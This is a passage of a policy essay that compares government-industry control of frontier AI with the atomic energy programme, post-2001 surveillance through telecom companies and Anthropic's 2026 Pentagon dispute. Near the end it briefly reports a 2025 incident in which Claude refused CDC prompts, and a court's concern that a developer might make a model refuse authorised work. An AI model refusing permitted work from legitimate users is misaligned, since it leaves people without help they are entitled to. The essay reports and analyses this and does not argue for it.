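| Funding | The federal budget | Mostly the utilities, with federal research and subsidies |
| Custody of the material | The Commission, or people it authorised | Licensed utilities, using government-owned fuel until the law changed in 1964 |
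| Release authority | The Commission, after a report to Congress and a 90-day wait | The Commission, in two stages |
| Permitted uses | The president for weapons, the Commission for the rest | Whatever the licence allowed |

The companies were less eager than the government. Early reactors were certain to cost more than coal plants, and an accident could bankrupt their owners. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but a serious accident might cost much more. Consolidated Edison said it would not load fuel at its Indian Point plant near New York until someone solved the insurance problem. A General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a reactor it was already building.

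Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the government added $500 million to the $60 million from private insurers. According to Walker, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily because he didn't want to give the industry a "blank check". The act capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. A study for the Commission that year estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the cap. Congress could vote more money after an accident but was not obliged to.

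The companies had a veto over civilian nuclear power and used it because they did not want to pay for a disaster, a motive that also protected the public. The government removed the veto by taking on most of the risk. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because victims of a moderate accident could count on money that a bankrupt utility might never have paid, and the country got an industry that Congress wanted. But a company that won't have to pay for the worst outcomes has less reason to refuse a dangerous project. Any government that offers AI developers similar protection would weaken one of the few checks that don't depend on officials.

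### Promoter and regulator

Under the 1954 Act, the Commission had to make weapons, encourage a private nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry. A dispute near Detroit soon showed how badly the last two duties conflicted.

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's panel of outside safety experts concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the application was still under review, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that the builders would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one to grant a conditional permit.

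Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, admitted that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before satisfying itself about safety, but he said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The Commission refused to give the experts' report to Michigan's governor. Ten years later, part of the reactor's fuel melted, though the accident did not harm the public.

Commercial competition then made the regulator's job much harder. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and together the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Designs reached 1,000 megawatts when nobody had run a reactor much above 200. The Commission had issued permits for 38 units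 larger than Oyster Creek before that plant opened in 1969. Its regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while their caseload grew by about 600%.

Shared control added a race between companies to the race between countries, and the regulator had reasons to want both to go quickly.

The larger reactors also posed a new danger. Experts had relied on the containment building to hold in radioactivity even if the fuel melted, but they realised in the mid-1960s that a big molten core might break through it. Safety now depended on emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested such a system on a miniature core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak, without reaching the core.

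The model was too crude to prove that real plants would fail. But the Commission had diverted money from this kind of research to breeder reactors, and it tried to keep the results from the public and even from Congress while it wrote interim rules. The hearings it finally held lasted 135 days and badly damaged its reputation.

Congress ended the Atomic Energy Commission's double role as promoter and regulator in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the weapons and research programmes to an Energy Research and Development Administration. Critics had long compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. The reform was also meant to speed up the licensing of plants, which President Nixon wanted after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Congressional staff had considered a split as early as the 1950s but advised against it, mainly because they thought it would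 be hard to find qualified people who only wanted to regulate.

Walker credits the Commission's staff with twenty years of conscientious regulation, including many requirements that the industry opposed. But the same agency needed the plants to succeed, so people couldn't tell whether its judgements were careful or just served that goal. A government that buys frontier AI, holds shares in its developers and also reviews their models would have the same problem.

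### The radiation experiments

The state also misused atomic energy against its own citizens. In 1994 President Clinton appointed fourteen private citizens to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments and gave them access to secret files. The committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995) identified nearly 4,000 experiments on people that the federal government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. The subjects included hospital patients, children, prisoners and military personnel.

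The most notorious experiments began under the Manhattan Project. Between April 1945 and July 1947, according to the Nuclear Museum, doctors injected eighteen people with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium. The doctors wanted data to help set safety limits for bomb workers and did not expect the plutonium to help the patients.

Most of the experiments were much less dangerous. The committee's full *ACHRE Report* found that most used small amounts of radioactive tracers, which probably did adults no physical harm. About 500 people in studies that gave radioactive iodine to children faced more than a minimal risk, and the committee expected 1.3 extra cases of thyroid cancer among them. Some seriously ill patients died soon after large doses, and the committee couldn't establish whether the radiation had hastened their deaths. Research of this kind also led to medical advances,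 including a treatment for thyroid cancer.

Uranium miners suffered far more. At least several hundred died of lung cancer after breathing radon, a radioactive gas, at levels the government knew were hazardous. Federal researchers studied the miners, but the government neither required the mines to install ventilation nor properly warned the men. Private companies ran most of the mines and sold the ore to the Commission, which argued that its legal authority began only once the ore left the ground. This partnership between companies and the state let each side say that safety was the other's responsibility.

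Secrecy made it much harder for victims to object. A 1947 Commission memo, quoted in the Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". That February, an official blocked release of a report on two plutonium patients because it could lead to a "devastating lawsuit". The committee's chapter *The AEC's Reaction* concludes that national security was evidently not the motive.

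The Commission had by then accepted that such experiments were wrong. In two letters in 1947, its general manager required that experiments offer a prospect of benefit to the patient and, by November, that patients give informed consent in writing. But the Commission seldom passed these rules on to researchers. It used them to decide which old experiments it could safely declassify, so the ones that broke the rules stayed secret. A full report on the plutonium injections remained closed to the public until 1971.

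Most of the 4,000 experiments were never secret, and the Commission openly advertised its supply of radioactive materials for medicine. Secrecy mattered most for the experiments that officials were least able to defend. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) notes that the committee thought secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation itself, though that is hard to accept if it includes the miners.

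Companies also hide embarrassing facts, but a company in court, as OpenAI now is, usually has to hand over the relevant documents. The Commission could classify its documents, and most of the plutonium patients never learned they had reason to sue.

### What civilian control checked

Congress created a civilian commission in 1946 partly to keep the bomb out of the military's hands. But from Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces had custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. They could use the weapons only with the president's direct or delegated authority. The 1946 Act had no rules on when a president could give that authority, so civilian control limited the generals much more than it limited the president.

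The Commission had little power to stop President Truman either. In October 1949 its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners also opposed it. Truman overruled them in January 1950.

Congress oversaw the Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses. The Commission was legally required to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". After the Detroit dispute, the Joint Committee won some lasting reforms. Senator Anderson, who had chaired it during the dispute, attached them to the insurance bill, which the Commission wanted too much to oppose. The reforms made the panel of safety experts permanent, opened its reports on licences to the public and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

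But the Joint Committee hardly checked the programme's growth. Its chairman in 1949, Brien McMahon, lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb. In 1956 two of its members proposed that the government build six reactors itself because companies were moving too slowly. Tsebelis would call the committee an absorbed veto player on these questions, since it wanted at least as much growth as the Commission did. It was more independent about safety, but it learned of the experts' doubts about the Detroit reactor only because Murray told it. The Commission later withheld information about the cooling tests from it too.

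Outsiders eventually did more. In 1969 Minnesota limited one plant's radioactive releases to about 3% of what the Commission allowed. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the Commission had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law. Independent scientists attacked the Commission's cooling rules, and some scientists at its own laboratories had the same doubts.

Nearly all of this concerned civilian power. Once companies had to apply for licences, people could read public documents, attend hearings and challenge decisions in court. The weapons programme, which stayed under full state control, allowed almost none of this. That counts in favour of shared control, provided the sharing takes place in public.

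### How far the comparison with AI holds

The 1946 Act would be hard to copy for AI because the technologies differ. Fissionable material was scarce, and making it took enormous plants that the government had built and already owned. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union despite the project's secrecy, but the Soviets still had to produce their own plutonium. Model weights are files, so a spy who copied them would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it. The Fuchs case also shows that state projects are not necessarily secure.

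AI chips are a closer parallel to plutonium than AI models are. Chips are physical, a few firms make the most advanced ones, and officials can count them. A government that wanted something like the 1946 monopoly would probably do better to control large computing clusters than to try to own every powerful model.

Frontier AI's commercial position is almost the reverse of atomic energy's in the 1950s. The government then held the technology and had to coax companies into using it, and participants at a 1957 industry conference saw little hope of quick profits for a decade. Frontier AI already belongs to companies with many customers and investors. The 1946 Act mostly kept atomic energy in state hands, whereas the proposed Manhattan Project for AI would have to bring existing private businesses into a national effort, which would cost far more and meet much stronger resistance.

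### Public ownership today

Some people want the government to take that step anyway. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that it should seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He treats this as a question of sovereignty, since a few very rich people control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. The public can't see inside the laboratories, so it can't tell whether they are building something catastrophic or exaggerating the danger to attract investors. Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct some industrial production.

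The complaint about visibility is strong, but public ownership alone would not solve the problem, since the Commission was publicly owned and hid a great deal. Ackerman also worries that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but seizure would hand their models to that same state. Seizure also faces serious legal obstacles. The Constitution requires fair payment for property that the government takes, and even the 1946 Act promised it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

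A milder proposal would leave the companies in private hands. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published by Vanderbilt University's policy centre in September 2024, Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the government build its own data centres and models, with its own staff, alongside the private industry. They would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities. For example, chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers might have to stay separate and serve all customers on equal terms.

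They argue that a public alternative would free the government from depending on a few firms and direct research towards unprofitable problems, including AI safety. They also think public employees in a classified facility should be the first to encounter a dangerously powerful system, because such employees are accountable to the public and have less reason to rush a release. They cite the Manhattan Project among their examples of what the government can achieve.

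The Commission's record supports part of this. A public laboratory would give officials their own evidence, which a regulator needs to judge independently. But classified work is hard to hold publicly accountable, as the case of the plutonium patients shows. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge past government abuses and call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Their plan would also make the government both a developer and a regulator, so it would need to separate those roles, as Congress did in 1974.

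Lockwood replied a few weeks later, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, that the government lacks the skills and can't simply buy them. Lockwood, who has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry, points to low pay, slow decisions and a workplace that frustrates ambitious people. A government data centre might also sit idle whenever Congress failed to pass a budget. Lockwood thinks the Manhattan Project is a poor precedent because the government has led mainly where there was no profit to be made, and AI is profitable.

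Lockwood's claim that the leading companies guard their facilities at least as well as the government guards classified data centres doesn't fit the low security levels that Belfield reported for the same year. The point about skills is much stronger. Lockwood prefers partnership, and one example is the national laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, which the government owns and contractors run. Both began as part of the Manhattan Project, so the government has had a way around its hiring problem since 1942. This arrangement may be harder to use now. DuPont had no other customers for plutonium, while an AI company that agreed to run a government laboratory would have to take engineers away from products it already sells, and would want much more than DuPont's one-dollar fee.

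## Secret surveillance through telephone and internet companies

The Manhattan Project's contractors worked in government-owned plants. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American intelligence agencies wanted access to the networks and servers of private companies, which carried much of the world's telephone and internet traffic. The agencies first asked the companies for help and later compelled it. The companies still owned their networks, while the government chose what to collect and kept the arrangement secret. This is the closest historical test of the worry that shared control combines private profit with state secrecy.

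### From letters to court orders

Presidents used to order wiretaps for national security on their own authority. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created a secret court to approve them. In October 2001 President George W. Bush bypassed that court by authorising the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to collect international calls and emails without a warrant when it suspected a link to terrorism. The NSA also collected metadata in bulk, which records who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

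The NSA sent companies letters asking for help. In the first letters, it told them that the president had authorised the request with the attorney general's legal concurrence, according to a leaked draft report by the agency's inspector general, excerpted by the blog emptywheel (2013). One company began supplying email content as early as October 2001. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later told investigators that the companies' staff needed to know the attorney general had approved the programme, according to a joint report by five agencies' Offices of Inspector General (2009).

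In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to approve the programme because its lawyers thought part of it was illegal. The companies kept cooperating, although for almost two months they had a letter citing the White House counsel's legal opinion instead of the attorney general's.

Publicity worried the companies more. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed the interception of calls and emails, and reporters at USA Today began investigating the telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the companies' unease about supplying the records then led the government to seek a court order that would compel them to do so. The government chose Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Congress was debating that section's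 renewal at the time, but the public debate did not cover the plan because the programme was classified.

A judge signed the order on May 24, 2006, without a written opinion. It required the companies to send the NSA their new call records every day for about 90 days, and the court kept renewing it. The companies now had legal protection, but their customers gained no privacy because the NSA kept receiving the same records without a break.

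Congress then specifically authorised the collection of messages, first in the temporary Protect America Act of 2007 and then in Section 702 of FISA in 2008. Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing foreign targets abroad and handling their messages. The court reviews the rules once a year but does not review each target. The government can then direct companies to hand over the targets' messages. The part of this programme that collects messages from internet companies became known as PRISM.

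| What the NSA collected | Authority | How a company could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Calls, emails and metadata, from October 2001 | The president's authorisation, until court orders replaced it in stages between 2004 and 2007 | By saying no |
| Bulk telephone records, May 2006 to November 2015 | A secret court order, renewed about every 90 days | By challenging the order in the secret court |
| Foreign targets' messages, since 2007 | Directives under rules that the court reviews | By challenging the directive, at the risk of fines |

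### Payments and the Qwest refusal

The government paid companies for their help. A leaked intelligence budget showed that the NSA expected to spend $278 million in 2013 on access to private networks, down from $394 million in 2011. The CIA separately paid AT&T more than $10 million a year for call records. These sums were small for the companies. Even the whole $278 million would have equaled only 0.2% of AT&T's 2013 revenue of about $129 billion. Payment made cooperation easier, but it probably wasn't the main reason companies cooperated.

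Other government contracts may have mattered more. In May 2006 USA Today reported that Qwest, which provided local telephone service in fourteen western states, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. A lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority, and refused when he learned it did not.

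In 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading for selling about $52 million of Qwest shares, and he went to prison. He claimed that he had been counting on secret government work when he sold the shares, and that the NSA had withheld contracts from Qwest after he turned down a request in February 2001. The judge excluded most of the classified evidence for these claims from the trial, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA retaliated. The request he described came before the September attacks, so it can't have been part of the programme that Bush authorised in October. Qwest suffered no known legal penalty for refusing, and another telephone company bought it in 2011.

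### Yahoo's fines

Yahoo refused to obey the directives it received under the Protect America Act, so the government took it to the secret court. In 2008 the court rejected Yahoo's argument that the surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo says US government threatened $250,000-a-day fines to get user data* recounts. Yahoo appealed and asked to withhold the data until the appeal was decided. The court refused, so Yahoo had to start handing the data over, according to Techdirt's *Yahoo Threatened With A Secret $250,000 Per Day Fine*. Yahoo then lost the appeal.

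The government asked for Yahoo's fine to start at $250,000 a day, a seemingly bearable amount for a company of its size, and to double every week. No company could have held out for long against that. The total would have reached $1.75 million after one week, $26.25 million after four, and about $7.2 billion after twelve, roughly Yahoo's revenue for the whole of 2008.

Feeney (2014) quotes Yahoo's general counsel as saying the company "had to fight every step of the way". But The Intercept (2014), citing the Washington Post, reports that officials used the ruling against Yahoo to press other companies to comply.

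Yahoo later put up less resistance. In 2016 Reuters reported that the company had secretly built software in 2015 to scan all its customers' incoming email for information American intelligence agencies wanted. Its executives had decided not to fight the demand, and its head of security left. Yahoo called the report misleading.

### Secrecy and immunity

Recipients of a Section 215 order could not tell the public about it, and Yahoo could not talk about its case. When the government published the appeal ruling in 2009, it removed Yahoo's name, and about 1,500 pages of documents came out only in 2014. This secrecy weakened an ordinary commercial check, because customers who cared about privacy did not know that Yahoo had resisted or which companies had cooperated, so they could not switch providers on that basis.

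Secrecy also weakened the court, which normally heard only from the government. Former judges told the oversight board that this was fine for individual wiretaps, but opposing views would have greatly helped them in ruling on entire new programmes.

Lawsuits were the remaining threat to the companies. After the press reports of 2005 and 2006, customers filed more than forty, and a federal judge refused to dismiss one against AT&T. Federal law set damages of at least $1,000 for each customer whose records a company had illegally disclosed, so a company that lost a case covering ten million customers could have owed $10 billion.

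In July 2008 Congress ended the threat from these lawsuits by telling courts to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request stating that the president had authorised the activity and that it was lawful. The letters that began in 2001 had included both statements. A judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and no court ever decided whether the companies had broken the law.

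Supporters of immunity reasonably argued that the companies had trusted official assurances in an emergency and couldn't defend themselves properly because the evidence was secret. They also argued that the government would struggle to get help in the next emergency if the companies that helped in the last one had gone bankrupt. But companies learned from immunity that a letter from the government was enough to protect them, whether or not the request was legal. When Congress capped liability for nuclear plants in 1957, it at least did so before any accident, whereas in 2008 it excused conduct that had already taken place and that most of its members knew little about.

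### What the oversight board found

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists classified documents that revealed the telephone records programme and PRISM. Senators and President Obama asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with members from both parties, to investigate. The board could hardly have done so earlier, because it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012 and its chairman had taken office about a week before the first story appeared.

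The agencies justified collecting everyone's telephone records by arguing that investigators couldn't know in advance which calls would matter. If the NSA stored all the records, it could start from a suspect's number and trace its contacts, then their contacts, and then a third layer. If every number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, one suspect would lead to 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 = 65,640 other numbers. Before each search, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the first number was linked to terrorism.

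A majority of the board concluded in January 2014 that the programme was illegal.

- The records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Nearly all the nation's calls could count as "relevant" only if the word lost its meaning.
- Nothing in Section 215 allowed a standing order for records that did not yet exist.
- The section let the FBI collect records, not the NSA.

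The board also found that the programme violated a separate law against telephone companies sharing customer records with the government. The board raised constitutional concerns but did not find the programme unconstitutional.

The board also could not find one threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Most of the useful leads duplicated the FBI's own work.

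Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, did not agree that the programme was illegal. The court had renewed its approval about every 90 days since 2006, so officials had good reason to think they were acting within the law. The board saw no evidence of bad faith, harassment or blackmail. But the NSA had broken the court's rules by accident on a large scale. Until 2009 an automated system compared incoming records with a list of nearly 18,000 telephone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the standard of reasonable suspicion.

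The board thought much better of the programme aimed at foreigners, which its July 2014 *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* judged valuable and legal at its core. The main difference was that the NSA picked individual targets under Section 702 and did not collect messages in bulk. The board knew of about 20 cases where the programme had helped an existing investigation and 30 where it had led to a new one, according to The Verge Today's *Oversight board that condemned nsa phone surveillance says prism is legal*. The board found no intentional abuse but was uneasy about some features, including searches for Americans' messages in the collected data.

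The same companies, agencies and secret court were involved in both programmes, but the telephone records programme produced few results, while a sceptical board found the Section 702 programme useful. Congress had debated and passed Section 702 in public with this kind of surveillance in mind. Government lawyers had secretly stretched the meaning of an existing law to cover the telephone records.

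### What changed after 2013

In May 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection. Congress ended it the next month with the USA Freedom Act. Under the act, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those connected with a particular suspect. The act also let the secret court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government. In early 2019 the NSA suspended this narrower programme too. The board reports that the agency had weighed the programme's intelligence value against its costs and its problems with compliance and faulty data.

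The internet companies changed their behaviour more than the telephone companies did. Several sued for permission to publish how many secret demands they received, and in January 2014 the government agreed to let them give approximate figures. They also encrypted far more of their traffic. Apple redesigned its phones in 2014 so it could no longer unlock them for investigators. By 2016 WhatsApp had introduced end-to-end encryption for all its users, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. A company that can't decrypt a message can't hand over its content, although it may still have account details and connection records, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out.

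Publicity had given the companies a commercial reason to resist. Customers abroad could now see that using an American service exposed them to American surveillance, and some could switch to non-American services.

### Section 702 in late 2026

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance continues because the secret court had approved another year of collection in March. That approval can run until March 17, 2027. President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence broke up a bipartisan deal to renew the law for three years. The House then rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

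The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies still have to obey existing directives, that they keep their protection from lawsuits, and that the court can hold them in contempt if they defy its orders. Similarly, the court ruled in 2008 that it could enforce a directive to Yahoo even though the Protect America Act had expired.

Supporters of renewal say the law protects the country from terrorists, hackers and foreign spies. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The NSA had 349,823 targets in 2025, all of whom were supposed to be foreigners abroad.

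The main dispute is about Americans who communicate with those targets. The FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant. Its count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, after Congress and the FBI tightened the rules. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, testified that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher. In *Section 702*, the think tank CSIS argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, and notes that the secret court has agreed four times. That court found compliance problems in March 2026, according to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in CyberScoop. The Justice Department is appealing because the ruling stopped it from using certain tools to analyse communications.

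Some members of Congress want to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Representative Jim Himes, a Democratic supporter of the law, predicting "a very different 702" if they wait until next year. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden and others oppose a quick renewal without major reforms. Congress had not settled the question by mid-November.

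When Congress last renewed the law, in 2024, it broadened the definition of which companies the government can compel. The definition probably covers a company that stores people's conversations with an AI chatbot.

### Consent as a veto

Before the court orders, a company could veto the collection of its own customers' records by refusing to hand them over, as Qwest did. This veto was weak because the NSA could still collect records from other companies. A dual veto also requires each side to judge for itself, and the companies knew little about the programme beyond what they read in the government's letters.

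After 2006 a company could refuse an order only by challenging it in the secret court. The telephone companies had lawyers who could read the law against sharing customer records, but a judge noted in August 2013 that no company had ever challenged an order for bulk records. A company that complied had legal protection and its customers would never know, while a challenge would have cost money and annoyed the government. Yahoo's case shows that a company could still act independently. It produced one of only two decisions that the secret court's appeal panel had issued by January 2014.

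The companies mostly wanted to avoid trouble, and the government could decide how much trouble each choice would bring. Profit from the surveillance itself was a minor motive, so the original worry needs some correction.

Direct state collection would probably have been worse for privacy. The NSA collected some data this way. In October 2013, leaked documents showed that it and its British counterpart had secretly tapped the cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. One document listed more than 181 million records from 30 days. Both companies were already handing over messages under Section 702. The tapping needed no order from the secret court, and the companies couldn't object because they didn't know about it. Collection through companies at least involved outsiders who could ask what legal authority the government had, go to court or talk to the press. Mark Klein, an AT&T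 technician, provided some of the best evidence in the lawsuit against the company.

Inside the United States, the NSA would have found it much harder to build its own access to every major network than to rely on the companies. Their help made it easier to monitor the whole population, and from 2001 to 2006 much of this surveillance happened without court approval or public knowledge. Open legal demands that companies could contest in public would have been better than either secret cooperation or secret tapping.

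Encryption later gave companies a stronger way to refuse surveillance requests, because they could make themselves unable to read the messages. An AI developer that runs a model for the government can't protect the public that way. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance, but a refusal like that depends on the terms of a contract and on whether the company can afford to lose the government as a customer.

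## A private supplier and a military customer: Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person deciding to. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by labelling the company a risk to national security. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

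Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on months of emails and the Pentagon's internal memos.

### A limit that existed only on paper

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was still the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud in March 2026, as The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* notes, citing Bloomberg.

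Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could restrict uses only through the contract, and had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once it handed a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it couldn't see what users typed, change the model or switch it off.

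Anthropic had more leverage over future models. Every improvement to Claude means training a new model to replace the old one, rather than updating it like ordinary software. The company could decline to supply the next model, and an old copy soon falls behind because the field moves so quickly.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

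### The ultimatum

On January 9 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to an Anthropic executive who attended, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree.

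Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as vital.

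Amodei refused publicly on February 26. On the day of the meeting, Anthropic had published the policy that dropped its promise to pause. In the same week, it gave up one safety commitment because of its competitors and kept two others despite pressure from its government. The commitments were not equally risky to keep, since Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing.

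On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The government had never before publicly given an American company this label, according to CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*.

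Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and he complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that the company's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

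### What the label does to a company

Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk, and Hegseth used both. One, from 2010, covers sensitive systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command and weapons. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Trump's directive and Hegseth's post went much further than either designation.

| Measure | What it covered | Position in late November 2026 |
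|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits | Threatened, then dropped |
| Trump's directive | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | A California court ruled that agencies broke the law by carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | The same court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Sensitive Pentagon systems | The same court ruled it unlawful |
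| Designation under the 2018 law | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In early March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors had to find out where they had used Claude, which is hard when Claude has helped write a product's code. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the designation applied only to work done directly under Pentagon contracts. More than a hundred business customers still contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

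Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the 2025 agreement. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only withdraw its own business, but the government could also frighten off other customers. This made refusing the government much more expensive than losing a contract.

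### Two courts and two definitions

Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on March 9. Judge Lin, in California, blocked the measures before her on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

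Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its lawyers had also stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

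The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed about the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary.

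The wording of the laws explains part of the split. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", so the government doesn't have to show that a supplier is an adversary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not meet this definition either.

The majority's reading could apply to many other companies, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The government's lawyers cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention only because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. If the possibility of such refusals in a future model counts as a security risk, the Pentagon could exclude any developer it distrusts.

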